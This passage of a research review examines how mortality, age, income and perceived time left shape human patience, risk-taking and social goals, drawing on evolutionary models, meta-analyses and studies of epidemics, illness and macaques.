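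Rogers's curve has nearly the opposite shape. For delays of five to ten years, he predicts that children discount slowly, young adults fastest, and older adults at a rate in between. Much of the disagreement about old age comes from different assumptions about what the old can do with a reward. An animal that can use food only for its own reproduction has little reason to wait once its fertility is running out, but a grandmother has more reason to wait if she can give the food to her grandchildren.

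Robson and colleagues predict a third pattern. Hunter-gatherers produce more food each year until about age 45. A young mother has little food to give her newborn, so a little extra does more good now than later, when she will have more. Young adults should therefore be more impatient than growth and mortality alone imply. After 45 the effect reverses, and older adults should be more patient than their rising risk of death implies.

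### Impatience as protection against threats

Levine and colleagues propose a reason for impatience that is unrelated to dying. In their model, farmers sow grain and harvest it later. Sheriffs spend grain on the means to punish farmers, then demand a share of the harvest. If a farmer refuses, the punishment comes one period after the payment was due.

A patient farmer will pay a lot to avoid the future punishment. An impatient farmer cares less about it, so the sheriff cannot demand as much from her and has less reason to invest in threats. But she also sows less grain. If the harvest is proportional to the square root of the grain sown, halving a farmer's discount factor from 1 to 0.5 reduces her farming profit by a quarter and the sheriff's demand by three-quarters.

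Patience has no such drawback for sheriffs, who evolve to be perfectly patient. Among farmers, impatience is more advantageous the more sheriffs there are. If sheriffs also provide enough of some benefit, such as protection, farmers evolve to be moderately patient. The population as a whole would do better with patient farmers, who produce more, and impatient sheriffs, who would waste less on threats.

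Impatient farmers can survive only if sheriffs can tell how patient a farmer is before making their demand. Otherwise sheriffs would demand the same from everyone, and patient farmers would outcompete impatient ones because they produce more. Levine and colleagues suggest that a sheriff might judge a farmer by how her parents behaved, but patient farmers would gain by pretending to be impatient. The model shows that threats could sustain impatience, but gives no estimate of how much human impatience arose this way.

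### Adjusting patience to local danger

Selection could also have favoured the ability to adjust patience to local danger. Life history theory is the study of how organisms divide their energy between growth, survival and reproduction over a lifetime. Researchers who apply it to people add the claim that those who grow up or live in dangerous places become less patient and have children earlier, because they may not be alive later.

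Robson and Robalino give a general argument for such flexibility. If conditions change from time to time and people can see the change, those who switch to the discount rate that suits the new conditions will eventually outnumber those who are stuck with one rate. Other animals adjust the timing of reproduction in a similar way. When a warmer climate gave North American red squirrels more spruce cones to eat, females had their first litters 18 days earlier on average.

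Under the formula for the baseline rate, a rise in danger for everyone does not change the favoured discount rate if births stay the same, because population growth falls by as much as mortality rises. A woman should become less patient if she faces more danger than the rest of the population, because her own mortality is higher but population growth is unchanged. The danger must also be hard to avoid, since patience might be the better response if effort could make her safer.

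Robson and Samuelson mention a finding that fits, from Margo Wilson and Martin Daly, who reported that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with higher mortality tended to have children earlier. But these neighbourhoods may have differed in many other ways, such as income and schooling, and when women have children is at best an indirect measure of patience. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence by reminding people of death and by studying bereavement and deprivation.

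### Do the models match observed impatience?

The models can account for discount rates of roughly 1% to 6% a year. Robson and Robalino consider about 5% close to most estimates from outside the laboratory. They doubt that the higher rates found in experiments reflect real impatience, and suggest that faulty perception or reasoning may inflate them. Enke and colleagues found that people make similar errors when no delay is involved, which gives this some support. But Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of 12% to 20% from outside the laboratory, and most of the American servicemen who chose a lump sum over yearly payments acted as if their rate was above 17.5%. The models explain at most about a sixth of the average rate of 33% found in experiments.

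They also fail to explain why people change their minds as rewards draw near. Rogers's discount rates fall as the delay grows, and so do Robson and Samuelson's if shared disasters affect some ages more than others. But in both models the rate depends on the age at which a reward arrives, not on how far off it is. A woman choosing between a reward at 40 and a larger one at 41 would make the same comparison at 20 as at 39, so she would not abandon a plan to wait for the larger reward merely because the smaller one was close.

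The models are hard to test because they depend on births, deaths and disasters in a past that left few records. Robson and Robalino note that a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1% might leave no trace in the geological record. This makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can assume enough unseen disasters to produce the discount rate they want to explain.

Comparisons between populations or species are more promising. If a population did not grow over the long run, ancestors with high mortality must also have had high fertility, and should have passed on more impatience. Robson and Robalino ask whether this could explain why Swedes are among the most patient people in a survey of 76 countries and Egyptians are less patient. They have no ancestral death rates to test this, and the two countries differ today in wealth and institutions. Robson and colleagues point out that birds face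 fewer predators than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size and put more energy into maintaining their bodies and raising their young. This suggests that danger affects how animals use their energy, but not necessarily how they choose between a small reward now and a larger one later.

Researchers can test the predictions about age on living people. A steady decline in patience through adulthood would favour Sozou and Seymour over Rogers, but the evidence would favour Rogers if people were least patient in their twenties. Neither result would be decisive, because income, debts and family duties also change with age.

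## Do people become more patient or more cautious as they age?

Theories disagree about how patience should change with age. The risk of death gives older people more reason to take a reward early. If an American discounted only because she might die, $1,000 in a year would be worth $999 to her at 30, $982 at 70 and $862 at 90. The gap between 30 and 70 is much wider over a longer delay. A 30-year-old has about a 98% chance of living ten more years and a 70-year-old about 75%, so on the same assumption the 70-year-old would value $1,000 in ten years about a quarter less than the 30-year-old would.

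Psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory also implies that older people will be less patient. According to the theory, people who see their time as limited turn from preparing for the future towards emotionally meaningful experiences in the present. Carstensen and Reynolds therefore argue that time preferences, which economists and psychologists have traditionally treated as stable, change as people see less time ahead of them.

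*Aging and Economic Preferences* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists several accounts that predict people become more patient with age. The brain's dopamine system weakens with age, which may make an immediate reward less tempting. Time seems to pass faster to older people, so a year's wait may feel shorter. They may also feel closer to their future selves. Evolutionary models make conflicting predictions. Rogers expects young adults to be the least patient. Sozou and Seymour expect the young and the old to discount the future most. Chu and colleagues expect the same pattern and predict that discounting is lowest around maturity.

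### Choices between sums of money

An influential 1994 study by Leonard Green, Astrid Fry and Joel Myerson found that older people were far more patient. Children discounted future money most steeply, young adults less so, and older adults least. Bagaïni and colleagues put the study's correlation between adult age and discounting at −0.72, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a negative value means that older people discount less. The next study in their collection, from 2002, found the opposite among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian rainforest, with a correlation of 0.30.

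Later studies mostly found little difference either way. In 2022 a team led by Kendra Seaman combined 37 studies with 104,737 participants and found a correlation of −0.068 between age and discounting, with a margin of error that included zero. Bagaïni and colleagues updated this work with newer studies, covering 115,496 people, and found a correlation of −0.04. This is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but age accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in discounting. Bagaïni and colleagues call the effect trivial because they treat any correlation smaller than 0.1 as too small to matter in practice.

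This result does not refute the survival arithmetic. Suppose a typical 30-year-old participant values $1,000 received in a year at $700 today. If only her risk of death had changed by age 70, she would value it at $688. Differences between participants in income, memory or mood could easily hide a $12 change. The result is a bigger problem for socioemotional selectivity theory, if the theory predicts a general shift towards the present.

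A correlation near zero could also arise if people grow more patient until middle age and less patient afterwards, because the two trends would cancel out. *Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* (2023), which combines results from 105 articles on people aged about 7 to 83, finds that discounting follows such a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at around 50. The U was steeper among people with shorter life expectancies. Children's steep discounting explains part of the curve, but not the rise after 50. Seaman's team, however, found little sign of a curve among adults in the 12 data sets for which they had individual participants' results.

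Lu, Lu and Lu (2022), in *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, found a U-shaped relationship between age and discounting among adults alone. They gave 242 Chinese participants aged 18 to 69 seven choices between an immediate sum and a larger one delayed by up to two and a half years. The U-shape was clearer for how old participants felt physically than for their actual age. Older participants in poor health felt older and discounted more. Participants' sense of how much future lay ahead of them did not explain the pattern, although it should have if awareness of limited time made them impatient.

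A low point in discounting at around age 50 also comes decades later than Chu and colleagues' model implies. *Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* suggests that parents have a reason to stay patient while still investing in their children, which would postpone the rise in discounting.

In some of the largest surveys, older people are less patient. *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience* (Sunde, Falk and Hermle, 2026) uses answers from about 80,000 people in 76 countries. It measures patience by combining hypothetical choices between earlier and later money with people's descriptions of themselves. This measure falls steadily with age.

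### Does income explain the disagreement?

Samples of young and old people often differ in income, and poorer people tend to discount more. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* found that income predicted discounting and age did not. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2024), in *Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting*, therefore compared people aged 35 to 50 with people aged 65 to 80 at different levels of household income. They found no age difference above $80,000, but the older group discounted less below $50,000.

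According to the buffering hypothesis, a shortage of money causes distress, and distress makes people impatient. Older people tend to be more emotionally stable, so the same shortage upsets them less. People with high incomes don't face the shortage at any age, so age should make little difference to their patience. In the 2024 study, the age difference in patience among people with lower incomes disappeared once the researchers controlled for distress.

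Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea again on a wider range of ages and sums in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*. They asked 596 people aged 20 to 80 to choose between a hypothetical sum now and $150, $2,500 or $30,000 after a delay of one month to ten years. If someone chose $2,500 in a year over $1,250 now, the immediate offer rose to $1,875. If she took that, it dropped to $1,563. After six choices, the immediate offer was close to the amount she valued as much as the delayed sum.

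Income made no difference to discounting among participants under 35, perhaps because many of them get help from their parents. Among those aged 35 and over, discounting fell with age in the lower- and middle-income groups but not among people with incomes above $80,000. The age difference in discounting was largest for the smallest reward.

The evidence for the buffering hypothesis is weaker than these results suggest. A significant age effect in one income group and no significant effect in another does not show that the groups differ, and the direct test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Distress did not explain the age difference this time. Discounting fell with age among college graduates but not among people with less education. Graduates tend to earn more, so if scarcity caused the age difference, one would expect the reverse.

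Income is also a poor measure of scarcity among retired people. A 75-year-old with a $40,000 pension, a paid-off house and savings counts as lower-income in these studies, but she may be under less financial pressure than a 40-year-old with the same income and three children. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that wealth, debt and financial knowledge could produce the pattern without emotional buffering.

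Choices about paying money fit the hypothesis even less well. A person who discounts a future bill steeply will put off paying it even if the bill grows. *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed monetary losses* reports that such discounting fell between the ages of 35 and 65 and then stayed about level until 80. The age difference appeared only among people with higher incomes, the opposite of what the team had found for gains.

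International data show the opposite trend among poorer people. Burro, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Patience decreases with age for the poor but not for the rich*, analysed a survey of more than 50,000 people in 65 countries. Respondents said whether they would prefer an extra month's income today or two months' income in exactly one year. In the poorest two-fifths of each country, the share willing to wait fell by about 2.7 percentage points with each decade of age, as Burro and colleagues reported in an earlier presentation. It hardly fell at all in the richest fifth. Both teams thus found that age makes little difference to patience among people with high incomes.

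The results may conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. Burro and colleagues asked about a single trade-off, in which waiting a year doubled the money. They also used larger sums for people with higher incomes, whereas Wan and colleagues offered everyone the same amounts. A low-income American may also have more security in old age than a poor person in most of the other countries.

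Burro and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Years of pressing needs may wear down poor people's patience. Or impatient people may save less and become poorer over their lives, so that the older poor are largely people who were always impatient. This sorting cannot be the whole explanation, because it would also move patient people into the richest group, yet the older rich were no more patient than the younger rich.

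### Is money the wrong reward to study?

Socioemotional selectivity theory could still be right if money is the wrong reward to test it with. Unlike a pleasant afternoon, money can be saved if it arrives today and inherited if it arrives after the recipient dies. An older person can therefore choose a larger, later payment without giving up anything they want to do now.

*Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use* (Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen, 2023) compared people's willingness to wait for meaningful time and for money. In the laboratory, 120 people aged 22 to 96 were given a set of boring tasks. They could replace five minutes of these with a more emotionally meaningful version that day, or replace a larger amount of time at their next visit, six months later. They also made similar choices about money. Older participants were less willing to wait for the meaningful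 time, but age made no difference to choices about money.

The researchers presented this result in a conference abstract without giving the size of the difference. The risk of death is unlikely to explain the difference, since even an 80-year-old has only about a 2.5% chance of dying within six months. Older participants may have valued their time more because they had less of it, as the theory holds. They may also have been less sure they would be well enough to come back, or less willing to put up with boring tasks.

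An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In *Adult age differences in decision making across domains*, Seaman, Gorlick and colleagues (2016) gave 92 healthy people aged 22 to 83 hypothetical choices about money, social rewards and health. Older people discounted the social and health rewards more than younger people did. The risk of death could contribute a little to this, because people can't leave better health to their heirs.

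If money is the wrong test, the theory is compatible with older people being as patient about money as younger people, but it still doesn't explain why they are sometimes more patient. One possible reason, unrelated to the time they have left, is that an experimenter's offer of a larger sum in a few months strikes them as unusually good. *The delay-reward heuristic* found that older adults expected smaller future rewards and longer delays than younger adults did.

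### Longer delays

Delays of several years are a better test of the survival arithmetic because the risk of death accumulates over time. In *The Effect of Delay Duration on Delay Discounting Across Adulthood*, Leverett, Garza and colleagues (2022) tested 288 healthy people aged 25 to 84 at 12 different delays. Older participants discounted less than younger ones at short and moderate delays, but about the same amount at five and ten years. Leverett and colleagues suggest that older people might discount more than younger people at delays beyond ten years, which they did not test.

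This is roughly what one would expect if older people were more patient in general but also considered their chances of survival. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not show that participants were thinking about death. Older people might also have trouble picturing what they would do with money at 90.

Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, also used delays of up to ten years. Among their 461 American participants, aged 18 to 96, older people discounted less overall. But Lu and Loeckenhoff summarised each person's answers with a single hyperbolic discount rate, k, which cannot show whether the age difference shrinks at the longest delays.

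Lu and Loeckenhoff also tested whether older people were more patient because they felt closer to their future selves, which would fit Parfit's argument about connectedness. Older participants did feel more connected to who they would be in ten years, but people who felt more connected did not discount money less. The age difference in discounting also remained after the researchers controlled for connectedness.

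### Do older people take fewer risks?

Most theories predict that older people will be more cautious. Socioemotional selectivity theory implies less risk-taking with age. Some evolutionary psychologists think that young people take risks partly to impress potential mates, and that this benefit shrinks as people get older. Older people may also have less to gain from a gamble, since they have had more time to build up money and status, and they may have less time to recover from a loss.

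For physical danger, by contrast, someone who cared only about how many years of life she could lose should become more willing to take risks as she gets older. An average American who dies in an accident at 30 loses about 50 years of life, while one who dies at 70 loses only 16.

In experiments, age makes almost no difference to how much risk people take. A typical task offers a choice such as $50 for certain or a coin toss for $100. Bagaïni and colleagues combined studies of 39,832 people and found a correlation of −0.02 between age and risk-taking, too small to distinguish from zero.

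The type of task matters a little. When people could only win money, older participants were slightly more cautious, with a correlation of −0.06 between age and risk-taking. Bagaïni and colleagues, who included newer studies, found no clear age effect in tasks where people must learn the odds by trial and error, though they could not rule out a small one. An earlier review had suggested that age matters more in these tasks, which would point to memory and learning as the cause of the age difference.

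In the second half of their 2026 paper, Wan and colleagues asked 592 people to choose between a certain sum and a chance of winning $150, $2,500 or $30,000. Caution increased from young adulthood to middle age and then changed little. This pattern was significant only in the lowest income group, but again the direct test did not show that the income groups differed.

When surveys ask people how willing they are to take risks, by contrast, older people describe themselves as more cautious. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found this in large national surveys, and Rui Mata, Anika Josef and Ralph Hertwig found it in many countries. Bagaïni and colleagues also cite a synthesis of studies that followed the same people over time, which found robust age effects in self-reported risk-taking.

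Self-reports and experimental tasks agree poorly even among people of the same age, so they may measure different things. People who call themselves cautious may be thinking of driving, sport or their health rather than coin tosses. A woman who gave up skiing at 65 because a fall could now break her hip may rate herself as more cautious, yet still accept the same gambles with money. Ageing has made skiing more dangerous for her but may not have changed her attitude to risk.

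### Birth year, memory and survival

The studies of discounting described here compare people of different ages at one point in time, so the differences they find may not be due to aging. The 75-year-olds in such a study grew up with different schools, jobs and interest rates from the 25-year-olds. If the older group is more patient, it may already have been more patient at 25. Researchers would need to follow the same people for decades to find out.

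Some of the impatience in old age may come from failing memory rather than from having less time left. *Factors affecting temporal discounting in older adults* (2019) reports that older people with better memory discounted delayed rewards less, while those with mild cognitive impairment discounted them more steeply. Studies that recruit only healthy volunteers will tend to miss this effect, which may be one reason results differ.

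Patient people may also be more likely to reach old age. In 1966, researchers in Sweden asked 13,000 children, aged 12 and 13, questions such as whether they would prefer 100 kronor now or 1,000 kronor in five years. *Patience could increase longevity* (Magnusson, 2022) describes a dissertation in which the economist Lisa Norrgren followed up these children and found that the patient ones were less likely to die before 65. A sample of older people will therefore contain a larger share of people who were patient all along, so average patience can rise with age even if nobody becomes more patient.

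### Separating age from the years a person has left

Within one country, people of the same age and sex have about the same number of years left on average, so it is hard to tell whether age or remaining life affects their patience. Sunde and colleagues therefore compared countries. Between ages 20 and 50, for example, expected remaining years fall by different amounts in the United States and South Africa. If remaining life affects patience, the difference in patience between 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds should be larger in the country where expected remaining years fall more.

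Across the 76 countries, ten more years of expected life went with an increase in patience of 0.16 standard deviations. Patience fell steadily with age, but when remaining years were held constant, it rose until about 60 and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Aging may therefore affect patience in two opposing ways. By Sunde and colleagues' estimate, the fall in an average American's remaining years between ages 30 and 70 would be associated with a drop in patience of about 0.56 standard deviations. Experience, or something else that comes with age, could offset some or all of this drop. If the balance differs between populations, that might help explain why some studies find older people more patient and others find them less patient.

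Sunde and colleagues stress that they found a correlation, not a cause. An age group with few years left may differ from others in many ways, such as the poverty or violence it has lived through. The link between patience and remaining years hardly changed when the researchers controlled for income, education, health, political violence and economic conditions over people's lives, so these are unlikely to explain it. But all the answers come from a single round of surveys, so the rise in patience until 60 could still reflect birth year rather than age. The researchers found no clear link between remaining years and willingness to take risks.

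Patience also rises again at the very end of life, among people with the fewest years left. Sunde and colleagues simulated a population in which patient people were more likely to survive each year, and got a similar reversal. They had to assume the size of this survival advantage, so the simulation shows only that selective survival could be the cause. Very old people thinking about their heirs would also look patient in a choice about money.

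## Do people change their goals when they see less time ahead?

Mortality may affect what people want as well as how long they will wait for it. A woman of 75 may be as patient about money as she was at 40, but now prefer an evening with her sister to a party full of strangers. Socioemotional selectivity theory attributes such changes to how much time people think they have left. Carstensen originally developed it to explain why older people report better emotional well-being than younger people, despite the hardships of old age.

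### From less time to closer relationships

*Taking time seriously* (1999) divides people's social goals into two kinds, acquiring knowledge and regulating emotion. Someone who goes to a party full of strangers may have a dull evening, but she may also meet a future employer or friend. Those benefits come mostly later, so exploring is worth less to her if she has little time to use what she learns. An evening with her sister is worthwhile even if it brings no later benefit. According to the theory, people who see less time ahead therefore explore less, give more weight to emotional meaning, and end up with fewer and closer relationships. These choices should also make them happier. The theory doesn't require people to become less patient, because even a perfectly patient person can have little time left.

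The proposed cause is how much time a person sees ahead, with age mattering only because older people usually see less. A young person who expects to die soon would then be expected to choose like an old one, and the reverse for an old person who suddenly expects many more years. Frailty, failing memory and the deaths of friends could also shrink an older person's social circle, but they would not lead to either of these results.

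*The Theory Behind the Age-Related Positivity Effect* (Reed and Carstensen, 2012) adds an evolutionary argument. People may leave more descendants if they pursue their own ambitions early in life and later turn to emotional goals, which usually benefit their relatives. In humans and some other mammals, for example, the young are more likely to survive if they have living grandparents.

People start narrowing their social circles in early adulthood. Carstensen (1992), in *Social and emotional patterns in adulthood*, reviewed interviews conducted with 50 people over 34 years. From early adulthood on, they spent less time with acquaintances and close friends and more with spouses and siblings. They also felt increasingly close to their relatives and close friends. The theory predicts this pattern, but an American of 30 still has about fifty years left, so marriage, children and work probably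 explain much of the change at that age.

### Choosing how to spend half an hour

To separate the effect of time left from the effect of age, researchers need to change how much time people see ahead. Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen did this in 1990 with a task in which participants imagined having half an hour free and wanting to spend it with someone. They could choose a member of their immediate family, a recent acquaintance they seemed to have much in common with, or the author of a book they had read. The relative offered emotional closeness, while the other two offered something new.

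Older people usually choose the relative, and young people spread their choices more evenly. When Fredrickson and Carstensen asked young people to imagine that their time was limited, they chose much as older people did.

Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, also tested the opposite change. In both the United States and Hong Kong, older people preferred familiar partners and younger people did not. When older people imagined a longer future, their preference disappeared. Other differences between old and young people don't easily explain this. For example, a 70-year-old might choose a relative because she has grandchildren, but she still has them when she imagines living longer.

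Asking participants to imagine a future also has a weakness, because they may guess what the researchers expect. Most people know that someone with little time left is supposed to want her family around, and they may give that answer whether or not they would act on it.

Britain's handover of Hong Kong to China in 1997 provided a test without this problem, because many residents saw it as the end of an era. A year before the handover, only older people in Hong Kong preferred familiar partners. Two months before it, younger people did too, but a year after it, only older people did again. Nobody's life expectancy had changed much, so the theory seems to apply to endings in general, not only death. But people were also anxious in the months before the handover, and anxiety may make people want to be with their families regardless of how they see the future.

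### Do epidemics make young people choose like old people?

In 2006 Helene Fung and Carstensen reported similar results for events that reminded people of death. During the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong, younger and older people chose the close partner equally often. After the epidemic's peak, older people again chose that partner more often than younger people did. Young Americans also made choices like those of older Americans shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

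The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a larger test. Jiang and Carstensen (2023), in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, gave the task to four separate samples of Americans, two at the first peak of the pandemic and two after vaccines had arrived. They excluded people who had caught the virus or whose family members had. Participants chose a partner for an online chat, and one option was a relative they had "not recently seen." The table gives the share of each age group who chose the relative.

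| Survey | Participants | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 254 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 | 577 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 | 527 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 | 490 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The age groups did not differ significantly in either 2020 survey but did in both 2021 surveys. Older people's choices hardly changed, while young people chose the relative less often once vaccines were available. Jiang and Carstensen conclude that young people had temporarily adopted the goals of older people because of the threat of death.

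However, they tested for age differences only within each survey, and report no direct test of whether the differences changed between 2020 and 2021. Their conclusion requires that test, as did the comparison of income groups in Wan and colleagues' studies of discounting. The April 2020 result is especially weak evidence that the age difference had disappeared, because the oldest group still chose the relative more often, by 11 percentage points, and the researchers had planned their sample sizes to detect a difference of 25 points.

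When the two surveys from each year are combined, the published percentages show a gap between the youngest and oldest groups of about 8 points in 2020 and 18 points in 2021. This 10-point increase could be due to chance, because its margin of error is roughly 11 points if the age groups in the 2020 surveys were about equal in size. The fall among young people alone, from about 65% to 54%, is probably too large to be due to chance. But much of that fall comes from the June 2021 survey, for which the researchers recruited participants through a different website. Between May 2020 and March 2021, when they used the same website, the fall was only 7 points.

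The study also has no baseline from the same population before the pandemic. Jiang and Carstensen point out that the 2021 results resemble those of earlier studies, in which roughly 50% to 75% of people chose the emotionally closer partner. But it is still unclear whether young people's choices changed in 2020 and then changed back.

The researchers also didn't measure how much time participants thought they had left. Young people may have chosen a relative because they feared for their parents and grandparents, or because lockdown had kept them apart. Jiang and Carstensen checked the first possibility by reading the reasons participants gave in May 2020. Nobody mentioned a threat to older relatives, and young people who named a particular relative most often named a husband or wife. Most participants said their family made them feel calm and protected. These answers count against fear for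 older relatives as the explanation, but they suggest that people wanted comfort in a frightening time, which they might want even if they expected to live to 90.

### People who are seriously ill

People with a serious illness can live for years knowing they may have little time left, whereas an epidemic may frighten people for only a few months. Carstensen and Fredrickson (1998), in *Influence of HIV Status and Age on Cognitive Representations of Others*, compared men without HIV, men with HIV but no symptoms, and men with symptoms. Their average age was 37. The men imagined spending time with various people and grouped them by how similar the experience would feel, which showed what mattered most to them. Like older people, the men with symptoms gave more weight to the emotional side of the relationship than the other two groups did.

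The men with symptoms probably had the least time left, as the theory requires. They were also the only ones who felt ill, and a sick man may care more about who will comfort him. Men who had the virus but no symptoms also had reason to expect a shorter life, but they did not show the same pattern. Death may have seemed further away to them, or the pattern may depend on being ill.

*Living With Limited Time* (Sullivan-Singh, Stanton and Low, 2015) studied 113 women with breast cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. At the time, about a quarter of women first diagnosed at this stage could expect to live at least five years. The researchers asked the women to list the goals they typically pursued, and compared these with the goals of 50 women of similar age and education who had never had cancer. The patients' goals were closer to those the theory associates with limited time. Over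 the next three months, unwanted thoughts about their cancer declined more among patients who had more of these goals.

*Socio-Emotional Selectivity in Patients With Severe Chronic or Life-Threatening Conditions* (Ingwald, Mussehl and Gaschler, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, mostly of people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and concluded that the findings consistently supported socioemotional selectivity theory. The most informative study in the review, by Martin Pinquart and Rainer Silbereisen, found that newly diagnosed cancer patients chose familiar and emotionally close partners more often than healthy people did. The difference was largest among young and middle-aged patients, who had lost the most expected years. Over the following six months, patients who thought their treatment was working became more interested in meeting new people. We would expect this reversal if their goals depended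 on how much time they saw ahead, although recovering patients may also have had more energy for meeting strangers.

The rest of the evidence in the review is weaker than the review's conclusion suggests. Ingwald and colleagues rated nine of the 13 studies as having a moderate or higher risk of bias. The other four examined whether patients with more support from family and friends coped better. Such support probably does help patients cope, but it helps most people, so this does not show that illness changed anyone's goals. None of the 13 studies tested whether patients' sense of time explained the link between their illness and preferences.

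Alzheimer's disease is also a poor test of the theory. People with Alzheimer's increasingly struggle to imagine the future, which is different from seeing that little of it remains. They may prefer familiar company because they cannot remember new people.

### Do monkeys also become more selective?

People might narrow their social circles without thinking about death if animals that presumably do not know how many years they have left do so too. Siracusa, Negron-Del Valle and colleagues followed 204 female rhesus macaques aged ten or older on the island of Cayo Santiago between 2010 and 2017 (*Within-individual changes reveal increasing social selectivity with age in rhesus macaques*, 2022). Half of the females that survive to breeding age die by 18.

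On average, a female monkey's number of grooming partners fell by 44% over eight years. About as many monkeys approached her as before, so others had not lost interest in her, but she approached fewer of them, especially if she had a low rank. She spent as much time grooming as ever, so she had not become too tired to socialise. The researchers tracked the same animals as they aged, so they could rule out the explanation that sociable monkeys had died younger.

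*Social network shrinking is explained by active and passive effects* reports that wild macaques in another population also had fewer partners as they aged, but did not become more selective. They spent less time on social contact overall, which may reflect frailty or declining motivation.

The Cayo Santiago results suggest that ageing alone could produce some of the narrowing of social circles seen in people. An animal that is losing strength may do best to concentrate on its most reliable partners, whether or not it understands death. But physical decline cannot explain why older people's preference for familiar company disappeared when they imagined a longer future. People may have both an inherited tendency to become more selective as they age and an ability to adjust their goals to the time they think they have.

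### Attention to good news

If people with little time left care more about feeling good now, they might also pay more attention to pleasant things. Reed and Carstensen define the positivity effect as older people noticing and remembering more positive information, relative to negative, than younger people do. Older people can therefore show the effect while still attending more to negative information than to positive, as long as they do so less than younger people.

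Researchers often measure attention with a dot-probe task. Two faces appear on a screen, one neutral and one happy, sad or angry. The faces vanish and a dot appears where one of them was. The participant presses a key to show which side the dot is on, and responds faster if she was already looking there. In an experiment that Mara Mather and Carstensen published in 2003, older people responded faster when the dot replaced a happy face than when it replaced the neutral one. When the neutral face was paired with a sad or angry face, they responded faster if the dot replaced the neutral face. Younger people did not show this pattern.

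Reed and Carstensen argue against two explanations that attribute this effect to an ageing brain. The amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, might respond less to bad news as it deteriorates, or negative information might take more mental effort to process. In one study, the effect was strongest in older people with good control over their attention. When the researchers gave participants a second task to do at the same time, older people remembered more of the negative pictures than younger people did. If mental decline caused the effect, poor control over attention and a second task should both make it stronger. The effect also disappeared when researchers told older people to concentrate on facts and details while choosing a doctor or health plan.

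This is good evidence that the positivity effect depends on people's goals, but it does not show that limited time changed those goals. Reed and Carstensen acknowledged that, as of 2012, no study had linked the effect to how much time people saw ahead of them.

Later experiments tried to make this link. *Limited time horizons lead to the positivity effect in attention* (2024) compared 31 people aged 75 to 93 with 92 people aged 18 to 23. The researchers led 40 of the young people to feel that they had less time left to live. These 40 and the older people paid more attention to positive than to negative pictures, but the other young people did not. Attending to positive pictures did not improve anyone's emotions. The preference appeared within half a second and grew no stronger after that. The researchers took this as a sign that it is more automatic than deliberate, contrary to Reed and Carstensen's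 account.

The results for memory are mixed. In 2016 Sarah Barber and colleagues reported that people who wrote about having a limited future later remembered more positive pictures, relative to negative ones, than people who wrote about a long future or another topic. *Replication of Thinking about a limited future enhances the positivity* (Stephenson, 2025) tried to repeat one of their experiments as a student project at Stanford, Carstensen's university. The 149 participants did one of the three writing tasks, watched a slideshow that included seven positive and seven negative pictures, and described as many as they could remember. Stephenson subtracted the number of negative pictures remembered from the number of positive ones and divided by the total remembered, so someone who remembered five positive and three negative pictures scored 0.25.

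The three groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.39). The study had close to an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so it could have missed a real effect. Stephenson also had to write some of the instructions herself, her participants were about 15 years older on average than those in the original experiment, and several said the pictures looked old. The writing task also changed people's mood in the original experiment, but not in this one. Perhaps participants put little effort into the writing, in which case the task may not have changed how they saw their future.

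Women with advanced breast cancer, whose time really was limited, did not show the positivity effect either. Sullivan-Singh and colleagues gave them the dot-probe task and found that they did not favour happy faces in attention or memory any more than healthy women did. Yet their goals had shifted in the direction the theory predicts. Limited time may therefore change people's goals without affecting their attention or memory, or the stress of cancer may have drawn the women's attention back to negative information.

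### Does a limited future make people happier?

The theory also has to explain why older people tend to feel better than younger ones. If the reason is that they see less time ahead, other people who see less time ahead should feel better too. Researchers usually test this with the Future Time Perspective scale, a questionnaire that Carstensen and Frieder Lang developed in 1996 to measure how much time and opportunity people see in their future.

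The results have mostly gone against the prediction. *Hour Glass Half Full or Half Empty?* analysed answers from 3,933 Americans aged 18 to 93 and found that the questionnaire measures both a sense of future opportunities and a sense that time is limited. Until about age 60, people focused more on opportunities, and after that increasingly on limited time. People who focused more on limited time were more preoccupied with negative events. Older people were less preoccupied with negative events than younger people, and the difference grew when the researchers compared people with the same view of their future.

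Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen (2022), in *Limited Future Time Perspective Is Associated With Lower Emotional Well-Being*, got a similar result from 1,101 people in the early months of the pandemic, including 156 in assisted living facilities. People who saw less time ahead felt worse at every age, although the researchers had expected them to feel better. Older participants tended to feel better despite their limited future, so something else must explain their advantage.

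These surveys do not show that a limited future makes people unhappy. Depression can make the future look empty, and bad health can both shorten a person's life and lower her mood. *Trajectories of psychological and social well-being preceding death* reports that well-being begins to decline as early as 11 years before death. An elderly woman may correctly see little time ahead because she is already ill.

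The SARS study is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it followed people over time. Younger adults who had chosen the close partner at the height of the epidemic recovered less from their distress afterwards. Older adults showed a slight, non-significant trend in the opposite direction. Turning to family may help people who do so at the usual age, but not those pushed into it early by a crisis. Or the younger adults who chose family may have been those who found the epidemic hardest to cope with.

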